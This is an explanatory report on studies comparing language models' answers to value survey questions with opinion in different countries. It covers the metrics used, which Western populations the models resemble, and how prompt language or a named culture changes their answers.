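# Western-centric values in multilingual language models, and national models adapted to local cultures

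## What does it mean to say that a language model has Western values?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on them, and people all over the world use these chatbots for work, study and advice. Some of their questions are about what is important, acceptable or right, such as whether divorce is justifiable or how much respect a society should have for authority. These value questions have no factual answer, and people in Sweden, Nigeria and India answer them very differently. The models' answers tend to resemble those of people in rich Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. Several governments and companies have responded by building their own models, meant to reflect a local language and culture.

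Researchers make the comparison with survey questions such as one from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked people in many countries whether military rule would be a good way of governing. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of Indians and Americans with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from the American company Meta. The researchers asked the model the question in English and did not tell it to answer as anyone in particular.

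| Military rule would be... | India | United States | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| (Refused to answer) | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

The model's answers are closer to the Americans', but not very close. More than a third of Americans chose something other than "very bad", and the model almost never did. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found the same pattern in a model from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

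The claim that a language model has Western values means that, over many questions, its answers are closer to survey answers from Western countries than to those from other places. The claim does not require that the model believes anything. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) caution in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that questionnaire answers may not predict what a model does in everyday use.

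### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up grammar, facts and common opinions. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Other developers often build their own models from it.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or on other rewards. Both pretraining and post-training could bias a model's values. In the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, most of the pretraining text was in English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans, although the developers also wrote a few principles to encourage perspectives from outside the United States.

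Most of the research concerns a model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. Researchers can then change the language of the prompt or add a cultural framing, such as an instruction to answer as a person from Thailand would. A human respondent gives one answer to each question, but a model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers either read the probability it assigns to each option or ask the question many times and count the replies.

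### Language, customs and values

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse: whether a model can speak a language, whether it knows the customs of the people who speak it, and whether its answers match those people's values. They cite an Arabic model that could write the language but connected prayer with drinking alcohol, which is a failure of cultural knowledge.

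Questions about customs have right and wrong answers, so researchers can mark a model's answers like an exam. One such question is which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). Another is whether it was acceptable for a guest in India to eat with her left hand. For questions about values, the only standard is what people in the country say, and they disagree with one another.

A model can answer questions about a country's customs correctly and still express opinions closer to those of another country. Mistral 3.1 24B, from the French company Mistral AI, answered 81% of the questions about Indian customs correctly. Yet on 94 opinion questions that divide Indians from Americans, its answers were closer to the Americans', as were those of every other global model that Agarwal and colleagues gave those questions. Developers mostly evaluate regional models on language tasks, but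 a buyer can infer little about a model's cultural knowledge or values from its fluency.

### The human yardsticks

The most common source of human answers is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. The Policy Institute at King's College London, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, counts over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since then. National teams repeat the survey about every five years, interviewing a representative sample of adults living in private households, regardless of citizenship and mostly face to face. For the seventh wave, the target was 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in small ones and at least 1,500 in large and varied ones such as India and China. Each team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, so teams in countries with dozens of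 smaller languages could leave those out.

Pew surveys fewer countries but asks more often about current affairs. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 30,000 adults whom Pew surveyed in 2025, by phone in most of the richer countries and in person in places such as India, Kenya and Brazil.

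A third yardstick comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. His questionnaire grew out of survey data from the employees of one large international company, and businesses still use it most. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which compares ten models with human data, the current version has 24 questions. These yield six scores:

- power distance (how far people accept unequal power)
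- individualism versus collectivism
- motivation towards achievement and success
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term versus short-term orientation
- indulgence versus restraint

The published country scores include an adjustment of unreported size, so researchers can check whether a model ranks countries in the right order, but not whether its scores are too high or too low.

With all three yardsticks, researchers usually treat a country as a proxy for a culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* does this too, but calls it a gross simplification, because values differ within countries. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of Greek men and 20% of Greek women consider homosexuality morally unacceptable. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana use, against 39% of those with one. A model could match the Mexican average exactly and still represent rather few Mexicans,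 so pluralism has to cover the range of values within countries as well as between them.

The opinions that models are compared with also change over time. In 2013, 59% of Kenyans said divorce was morally unacceptable; by 2025 only 30% did. In India the share rose over roughly the same period, from 53% to 65%. Studies that use the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, compare recent models with opinions that are several years old. The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and was scheduled to end in 2026.

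### Distance on the cultural map

Much of this research reduces the World Values Survey to a chart by Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel, who used ten of the survey's questions to place each country on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are to plan their lives apart from obligations to kin. The survey's own account describes the drift of countries towards the secular, self-expressive corner as moral progress, but one can use the coordinates without accepting that view.

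The ten questions concern:

- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- signing petitions
- the importance of God
- homosexuality
- abortion
- national pride
- a choice among national priorities
- the qualities that children should learn

A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the two weighted combinations of these answers along which respondents differ most. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map for 107 countries and territories from 2005–2022 data and then put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models, converting the replies to coordinates with the same weights. They varied the wording of the instruction ten ways for all but the oldest model and averaged the results. The gap between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is the ordinary straight-line distance:

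d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Newer papers, including *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), still use the method.

The map is easy to read, but its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, and it reduces each country to a single average point. Tao and colleagues also had to exclude Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. In Egypt, for instance, interviewers did not ask about homosexuality in the seventh wave. The excluded countries therefore probably include some of those whose opinions differ most from Western ones.

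### Similarity of answers

The other common measure uses the full distribution of answers to each question. Durmus and colleagues introduced it for comparing models with countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are, and averaged the scores over the questions.

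To compute it for two sets P and Q, take their midpoint M, the average of the two percentages for each option. Then measure how far each set diverges from the midpoint, average the two results and take the square root:

distance = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ]

With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 when the percentages are identical and 0 when the two sets have no answer in common.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the question is whether divorce is acceptable.

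| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 10% | |
| Country A | 70% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Country B | 30% | 70% | 0.46 |

The midpoint between the model and country A is 80% and 20%. The average divergence from it is 0.047, its square root is 0.22, and the similarity is 0.78. For country B, the midpoint is 60% and 40%, the average divergence is 0.296, its square root is 0.54, and the similarity is 0.46. The model is therefore closer to country A on this question.

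The score depends on how closely the full spread of opinion matches, not just the majority view. Suppose a second model answered "acceptable" every time. Its similarity to country A would be 0.59, lower than the 0.66 between countries A and B, even though most people in B disagree with the majority in A. A model that almost always gives the same answer will therefore appear dissimilar to every country where people disagree.

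The choice of questions and the treatment of ordered options both affect what the numbers mean. An average over thousands of questions includes many on which countries hardly differ, so Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 94 on which the similarity between India and the United States was 0.6 or less. The Jensen-Shannon distance does not depend on the order of the options, so confusing "very bad" with "somewhat bad" counts as much as confusing it with "very good". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the earth mover's distance instead. This measure gives more weight to larger jumps along the scale.

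### What "Western" stands for

Researchers use "Western" to make several claims. Durmus and colleagues define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia, and also call the bias WEIRD, a label for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations that psychologists have mostly studied. Tao and colleagues make a narrower claim about English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Other researchers describe models' values as American.

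Western countries differ from one another on moral questions. In the Pew data from Evans and colleagues, 4% of Swedes and 5% of Germans call divorce morally unacceptable, compared with 23% of Americans, 30% of Kenyans and 65% of Indians. On this question Americans are closer to Kenyans than to Swedes. Similarly, 39% of Americans call homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 5% of both Germans and Swedes. A model that rarely objects to divorce or homosexuality therefore has Swedish rather than American views on these questions.

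Even the broad label fits imperfectly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* finds that its ten models lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan is rich, industrialised and democratic, but not Western. (The comparison covered only eleven countries, so neither Sweden nor Australia could have come out on top.)

### What counts as a national model

A national model is one that developers build or adapt for a particular country or region, usually with public backing. Many people call these models "sovereign", but the word has no settled meaning, and a sovereign model is not necessarily an attempt to change a model's values. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes governments with quite different aims. Chile and Taiwan are investing in home-grown open models for cultural autonomy, while Britain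 set up a £500 million unit to promote economic growth and national security.

A developer's location also doesn't establish whether a model has Western values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) groups models by the region they are intended for, because a model like AceGPT, which is for Arabic speakers, comes from both Saudi and Chinese institutions. Many national models are also built on other developers' models. Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, is adapted from Mistral 3.1 24B. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it about military rule, it assigned a 98% probability to "very bad", the answer that 17% of Indians gave.

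## Whose values do models express when no culture is named?

When a prompt does not specify whose views to give, a model's answers to value questions usually resemble those of some rich Western population. Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly since 2022, using several questionnaires and models from both American and Chinese companies. Researchers agree less about which Western population the models resemble, and on some questions the models do not resemble any population.

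### Early findings

The first of these studies was *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022). Johnson, Panai and colleagues asked GPT-3, which OpenAI had launched in 2020, to summarise texts with a clear moral or political message rather than answer a questionnaire. They then looked for summaries in which the message had changed. GPT-3 turned part of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties. It turned a 2015 speech in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration.

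Johnson and colleagues linked these changes to American opinion. In the World Values Survey, for example, 69.5% of Americans put freedom before security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) revisits the GPT-3 results and explains that the "accent" meant the model's moral centre of gravity, not its way of speaking.

The study was exploratory. The researchers chose texts that conflicted with majority opinion in the United States, ran each one only three to five times and judged the changes themselves, so they were more likely to notice shifts in an American direction. Some texts kept their message, including a Colombian Indigenous manifesto and a UNESCO recommendation on AI.

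A year later, Durmus and colleagues measured the pattern using survey questions. They released the questions as a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers could use to test other models. The default answers of the Anthropic model they tested were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treated ChatGPT as one more country in the World Values Survey. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports from an interview with Atari that the comparison covered 94,278 people in 65 countries. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those from Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and the results changed little when the team repeated the analysis with newer models. Atari and colleagues also gave the model psychological tests of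 how people think. The further a population was culturally from WEIRD societies, the less the model's results resembled that population's (a correlation of −0.70).

Tao and colleagues then placed five OpenAI models on the cultural map. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4o to Finland. Jordan was the farthest country from all four. The researchers had told the models to answer as an "average human being" or something similar, such as a "world citizen". What the average human being thinks is a factual matter and differs from what the average Finn thinks, so the result is harder to excuse as a harmless opinion.

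### Newer models

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) put Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models from five companies. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times as "an average person", at the maximum randomness setting so that the replies would vary. They calculated the six Hofstede scores for each model and added up the differences from the published scores of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Lower totals in the table mean a closer match.

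| Model | United States | France | China | Closest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52 | 153 | 258 | United States |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 205 | 237 | United States |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98 | 173 | 314 | United States |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 155 | 223 | United States |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 219 | 161 | United States |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 181 | 82 | 145 | Iran (68) |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 224 | 218 | Japan (179) |
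| GPT-4 | 195 | 100 | 121 | Iran (89) |

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. The developer's own country did not predict which country a model was closest to. Both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were farther from China than from any other country, the French Mistral Large was farthest from France, and two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were farthest from the United States.

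The distances between models and countries are uncertain because Hofstede's published scores include an adjustment of unreported size. Luther and Brown therefore had to choose their own constants, which they set so that their models' scores centred on 50. Other constants would move all the models together and could change which country is closest. The differences between models do not depend on the constants, and they are large. GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4 on individualism and 44 points lower on power distance, although both come from OpenAI.

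*Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) compares four models, one each from the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, on the first 45 questions of the World Values Survey. It finds that the models' answers are closest to those of the American population, and that the American model, GPT-4o, is the most liberal of the four.

The skew has not disappeared in 2026. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus and three American ones (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) against 40 countries on their own version of the cultural map. They asked each model to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer the survey questions, without saying where these adults lived. The resulting positions were on average 0.49 units from the real countries for Claude, 0.53 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT and 0.62 for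 Qwen. (These units are much smaller than those of Tao and colleagues.)

For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model with no information about any particular country could have done better by placing its unnamed population at the centre. The answers of all four models therefore reflected some other population. Daryani and colleagues do not report which country that population was closest to, so their result shows a skew but does not establish that it is Western.

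### Advice instead of survey answers

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user's family has found them a suitable person to marry and is already making plans, but the user feels no emotional connection. In another, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents at home. Each dilemma ends with the question "What should I do?"

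Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated all 840 replies on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. The two models' ratings correlated moderately (0.575). Replies to English prompts that named no country averaged 4.23. A second set of replies to the same prompts averaged 4.17. The audit counts this second set under Nigeria because English is its study language for that country.

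The audit's headline figure, a gap of 0.76 points between the models' advice and local values, is an average over all the replies, including those to prompts in other languages or with a named country. Jeripity Venkata calculated it by subtracting a benchmark based on World Values Survey answers from each rating. These benchmarks are doubtful because the audit's question numbers do not match the survey. For example, the audit takes obedience from question 31, but in the survey's seventh wave obedience belongs to the list of children's qualities, questions 7 to 17. The 0.76 figure is therefore unreliable, as are the gaps for single countries, which run from +1.85 for Nigeria to −0.43 for Japan.

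Comparing the three models with each other is safer, since the same benchmarks apply to all of them. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave almost equally individualist advice, differing by 0.017 standard deviations. Gemini's advice was less individualist by about 0.45 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

A score of 4.23 does not by itself show that the advice is Western. The audit did not ask people in any country what they would advise, so the score can only be compared with the midpoint of the scale. Several dilemmas also make clear what the user wants. One woman writes that she does not want to give up her career, and another user feels a genuine need for therapy that a doctor has recommended. Sympathetic advisers in many countries might side with them. Jeripity Venkata also points out that the two judges may share the bias of the models they are judging.

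### Which West?

The evidence for the United States, the most obvious candidate, is mixed. It is the closest country for most of Luther and Brown's models and in *Mirroring Cultural Dominance*, and Durmus and colleagues found it among the closest. But Tao and colleagues list the three closest countries for four GPT models, and the United States is not among them for any of the four. Atari's team found Germany and three English-speaking countries other than the United States closest. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared ten models and placed the United States in the closest group with the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

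Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of countries. Luther and Brown included only two Western countries, so a model with Dutch or Swedish values could only be matched to the United States, France or a non-Western country. Yet four of the five models closest to the United States were closer to Iran or India than to France, which is hard to reconcile with a single Western set of values.

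The questions probably matter just as much. Several questions behind the cultural map are about religion, abortion and homosexuality, on which Americans are more conservative than most people in northern Europe, so a permissive and secular model will be placed near Scandinavia or the Netherlands. Hofstede's questionnaire is mostly about jobs, bosses and private life, so it doesn't measure that difference. GPT-4 was nearest to Australia on the cultural map but nearest to Iran on Hofstede's scores, although the Hofstede comparison included only six countries and Australia was not one of them.

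A model's estimates of American norms can also differ from Americans' actual views. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that four models' ratings of how acceptable behaviours were in an unnamed society closely matched their own estimates for the United States. Among actual ratings from 90 societies, however, Americans' ranked only between 4th and 24th closest to the models' ratings for the unnamed society.

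I think these results place recent models near northern Europe on sexual morality and religion, and less clearly near the English-speaking countries on other matters. Exact rankings deserve little weight because positions on the cultural map are noisy. For example, GPT-4o's distances of 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra are effectively equal.

### Which topics drive the skew

In the version of the map that Daryani and colleagues use, answers about homosexuality, petitions, trust, happiness and national priorities place a country on the axis from survival to self-expression values. Answers about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and children's qualities place it on the axis from traditional to secular values. A country counts as more traditional if its people want children to learn religious faith and obedience, and as more secular if they prefer independence and perseverance.

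Tao and colleagues found that all five GPT models leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts. The models varied more on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave clearly secular answers, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, and there was no trend over time. The models therefore lean more consistently towards tolerance of different ways of life than away from religion or obedience.

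Personal autonomy stands out most in the advice audit. The two judges also rated how strongly each reply favoured autonomy, deference to authority and family, but Jeripity Venkata kept only DeepSeek-V3's ratings because the other judge's were bunched too closely around the middle. Autonomy averaged 4.37 for Gemini and over 4.6 for the other two models. Family averaged 2.77, slightly below the midpoint, and deference to authority 3.15, slightly above it. These averages include replies to prompts that named a country, so they don't measure the models' defaults alone, but the preference for autonomy held across all ten dilemmas.

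The advice was more individualist on some topics than on others. The models could apparently encourage a user to defy their parents, but they tended to recommend caution and deference when a user was certain that a manager had made a harmful decision. Jeripity Venkata suspects that they learned this deference from human-resources guides and similar professional writing.

"Individualism" can also mean different things in different tests. Hofstede's measure depends on how much people value things like job security, interesting work and a job their family respects. Claude Opus 4 scored 78 points below DeepSeek V3.1 on this measure, yet both were closest to the United States when Luther and Brown added up all six scores. A later Claude model was among the more individualist advisers in the audit. These results are compatible, since someone who values a secure job may still tell a friend to turn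 down an arranged marriage, but a finding about individualism in one test is weak evidence about the other.

### Outside every surveyed population

A model described as having "American values" can still be far from American opinion on some questions. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, whereas about 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

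However, the model put 67.3% of its probability on "depends on the situation", and in a written reply it added that as an AI system it did not make moral judgements. Some of its distance from human opinion therefore comes from not taking sides rather than from being more permissive. To tell a liberal model from an evasive one, researchers have to look at which options it chose, not just its survey score.

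A model can fall outside the human range in two ways. Its typical answer may be more extreme than any country's, or the model may give a common answer almost every time, even though a sizeable minority in every country disagrees. Llama's 99% for calling military rule "very bad" is at least partly the second kind, since most Americans gave the same answer. An American could be completely confident in that view and still be quite ordinary. But a model that gives the same answer to millions of users has more influence than one person, and its answer doesn't represent the views of the many Americans who disagree or of most Indians.

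*Which Humans?* reaches a similar conclusion using psychological measures. Atari and colleagues describe the models' responses as an outlier compared with human data from around the world, though they most resemble the responses of people from WEIRD societies.

Where models differ from Americans on social questions, they are now usually more liberal. On the cultural map, several GPT models come closest to countries like Sweden, where far fewer people object to homosexuality than in the United States. GPT-3, by contrast, summarized a United Nations text on women's reproductive choices in a way that leaned towards opposing abortion, and it described a Spanish minister's speech for Pride as saying that the gay and transgender cause was not feminist. In 2022, "an American accent" could mean the views of American conservatives, but using the phrase in that sense for the later chat models would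 be misleading.

### Culture, or education, wealth and youth?

The models may resemble prosperous, educated or young people wherever they live, rather than reflect Western culture in particular. Rich countries with educated populations tend to have more secular and self-expressive values, and most Western countries are rich and educated.

Most training text comes from the internet, and the people who write there are not a random sample of their countries. Johnson and colleagues cite figures from around 2021 showing that a third of internet users were aged 25 to 34. In the United States, 86% of people with incomes below $30,000 were online, compared with over 98% of those above $50,000. In Africa, 37% of men used the internet but only 20% of women. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, add that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate, or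 to have their writing in a form AI companies can easily collect.

Differences within countries also make national averages a poor test. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types by their basic values and finds that countries differ mainly in how common each type is. The rarest type, about 10.5% of respondents, puts unusual weight on stimulation, power and making one's own choices. A model could resemble a type that is common in one country and uncommon in another without having learned anything specific to either.

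Most of the studies cannot settle the matter because they compare models with whole countries. *Which Humans?*, for example, reports a correlation of −0.70 using distance from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. That measure combines several traits, so the correlation does not show which of them matters.

Rich countries outside the West offer a partial test. If wealth and education alone explained which countries models resemble, models should be fairly close to Taiwan, which is rich and well educated. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was 2.40 units from Taiwan, almost exactly its average distance from all 107 countries and territories (2.42), and twelve times as far as it was from Finland. Luther and Brown's eight models were on average farther from Japan (209) than from much poorer India (159), though this comparison depends on their choice of constants.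 But *LLMs and Cultural Values* found Japan among the countries its models resembled most. National wealth is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the evidence against it comes from a handful of countries.

Age and education are harder to rule out than national wealth. Americans are rich and well educated too, so national wealth does not explain why several models are closer to Swedes than to Americans, but the views of young American graduates might. To find out, researchers would have to compare the models' default answers with those of groups inside each country, such as young graduates in Lagos and retired people without a degree in Ohio. The objection would fail if the models were closer to the Ohioans, but if they were closer to the Nigerians, "Western" would be the wrong word for much of the skew.

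If the skew comes largely from who writes online, training a national model on more of the country's own web text would move it towards the values of that country's younger, richer and better-educated people, which the rest of the population might still not share.

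## Does asking in another language, or naming a culture, change the answers?

Most of the results so far come from English prompts that do not name a country. Users can also write in another language or name a culture in the prompt. The two are easy to confuse, because someone who asks a question in Turkish may expect an answer that suits Turkey even if they don't mention the country.

Asking in another language and naming a culture both change a model's answers. Naming a country usually brings the answers closer to opinion in that country. Asking in the country's language often does too, but by less. For most non-Western countries, even a model given both prompts is further from local opinion than it is from German or American opinion when given neither prompt.

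### Separating language from framing

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, published in a journal in July 2026, tests the effects of prompt language and a named culture, separately and together. The researchers put 39 questions from the World Values Survey and all 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models in eleven languages. They paired each language with one country, for example Arabic with Egypt, Portuguese with Brazil, Hindi with India and English with the United States. The other languages were Chinese, Dutch, German, Japanese, Persian, Russian and Turkish. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers ran every prompt twelve times and collected 332,640 answers. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, are older than the publication date suggests.

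For Turkey, the three main versions of a prompt were:

- the question in Turkish, with an instruction to reply from the perspective of a human
- the question in English, with an instruction to reply as a Turkish person
- the question in Turkish, with an instruction in Turkish to reply as a Turkish person

The researchers also tried a fourth version with no perspective, but the models kept switching between answering as people and answering as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important in life, and sometimes as not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. The researchers left these answers out of the comparisons with human data.

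Changing the language made the answers vary between countries about as much as naming the country did. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' answers varied nearly as much as people's. The difference lay in whether they varied in the right direction. To find out, the researchers took one question at a time and correlated the models' average answers for the eleven countries with the averages of the people who live there. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' answers rise and fall from country to country exactly as people's do, and 0 would mean no relation. These are the averages over 23 World Values Survey questions on which countries clearly differ, and over Hofstede's six scores:

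| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language alone therefore varied the answers a lot, but most of that variation had little to do with how countries actually differ. Surprisingly, asking as a Turkish person worked less well on this measure in Turkish than in English. The researchers suspect that models store their knowledge of how countries compare mostly in English, which would bear on where in training the skew arises.

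Framing worked best on questions such as the importance of religion, which is rated from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important").

| Country | People | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| India | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| United States | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
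| Russia | 2.46 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.40 |
| Netherlands | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.32 | 3.29 |

When asked in Turkish or Hindi without a country being named, the models rated religion more than a point less important than Turks and Indians do. Asking in English and naming the country removed most of the error, but it overcorrected for some countries, portraying Indians as more religious than they are and the Dutch as less religious.

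This overshooting can produce stereotypes. In Japan, only 25% of people list hard work among the most important qualities for a child to learn, the lowest share of the eleven countries. The models listed it in 51% of their answers when asked in Japanese and in 73% when asked in English to answer as a Japanese person, so naming the culture produced a larger error than asking in Japanese. Some answers were more obviously stereotyped. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade", and Gemini, asked as a Dutch person about an ideal job, described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

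### Moving towards a country without reaching it

The researchers also ran the calculation the other way round, taking one country at a time and checking whether the models gave high ratings to the things that people there rate highly. The average correlation with the intended country was 0.47 for prompts in the local language alone, 0.55 for English prompts that named the country, and 0.57 for prompts in the local language that also named the country, so adding the local language no longer lowered the correlation.

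The results differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table compares each set of answers with opinion in the intended country and with opinion in Germany.

| Intended country | Local language only: match with that country | Match with Germany | English, country named: match with that country | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
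| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

In six of the seven rows, the answers match German opinion better than local opinion, whichever prompt the researchers used. In those rows, they also match opinion in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan better than local opinion. The match with Japan is less surprising because Japanese people's own answers to these 23 questions correlate strongly with Germans' answers. The answers match German opinion slightly better when the questions are in Chinese (0.81) than when they are in German (0.76).

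Only the Arab framing moved the models away from this group, but their answers as an Arab person matched opinion in Iran (0.67) and Turkey (0.62) better than opinion in Egypt (0.48). The weaker match with Egypt may come partly from the data, since Egyptian interviewers skipped four of the questions, all about sex.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether answers are at the right level. The survey asks people to rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Iranians average 1.60, Turks 2.08 and the Dutch 9.03. Across the three versions of the prompt, the models averaged 7.75 for Iran, 7.87 for Turkey and 9.98 for the Netherlands. They put the countries in nearly the right order but overestimated Iran's average by about six points on a scale that spans nine. On most of the ten moral questions, the gap between the most and least permissive countries was two to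 four times smaller in the models' answers than in people's.

The models' answers on beating children were also hard to shift, but they erred in the opposite direction. No model under any prompt rated it as justifiable as the average Egyptian, Brazilian or Indian does. Developers may well want this, but it means that cultural framing cannot accurately represent views in those countries, and a user who asks for those views will get an answer that understates how justifiable people there consider it.

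### When switching language does help

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report more favourable results for asking in another language. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 144 World Values Survey questions and had each model give a percentage for every option. They then used the earth mover's distance to score how similar these percentages were to the survey results in ten countries, with 1 for a perfect match.

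The researchers started from three kinds of English prompt. The first named no country, the second told the model to pretend to be from the country, and the third also supplied five real survey results from there. They then translated each prompt into the local language. With eight models and ten countries this made 240 comparisons, and the translated prompt gave the better match in over 82% of them. Here are the average scores for the two countries that the paper reports in full:

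| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| English, country named, five real results | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Local language, country named, five real results | 0.877 | 0.890 |

The 82% counts how often translation helped, not how much, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The gain from language alone was about 0.02 for both countries, and for most individual models it was too small to be statistically significant. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also found that language usually helps, regardless of how much. For ten of the eleven countries, all except Russia, prompts in the country's own language matched its opinions better than prompts in the other languages did.

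Asking DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese brought its answers closer to Chinese opinion, but not as close as its English answers were to American opinion. When Liu and colleagues asked in English and named no country, the model scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.817 for China. Asking in Chinese raised the score for China to 0.850, and telling the model to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.883. The score caught up with the American one only when the researchers also showed the model five real Chinese survey results (0.898), which a user in China is unlikely to have to hand.

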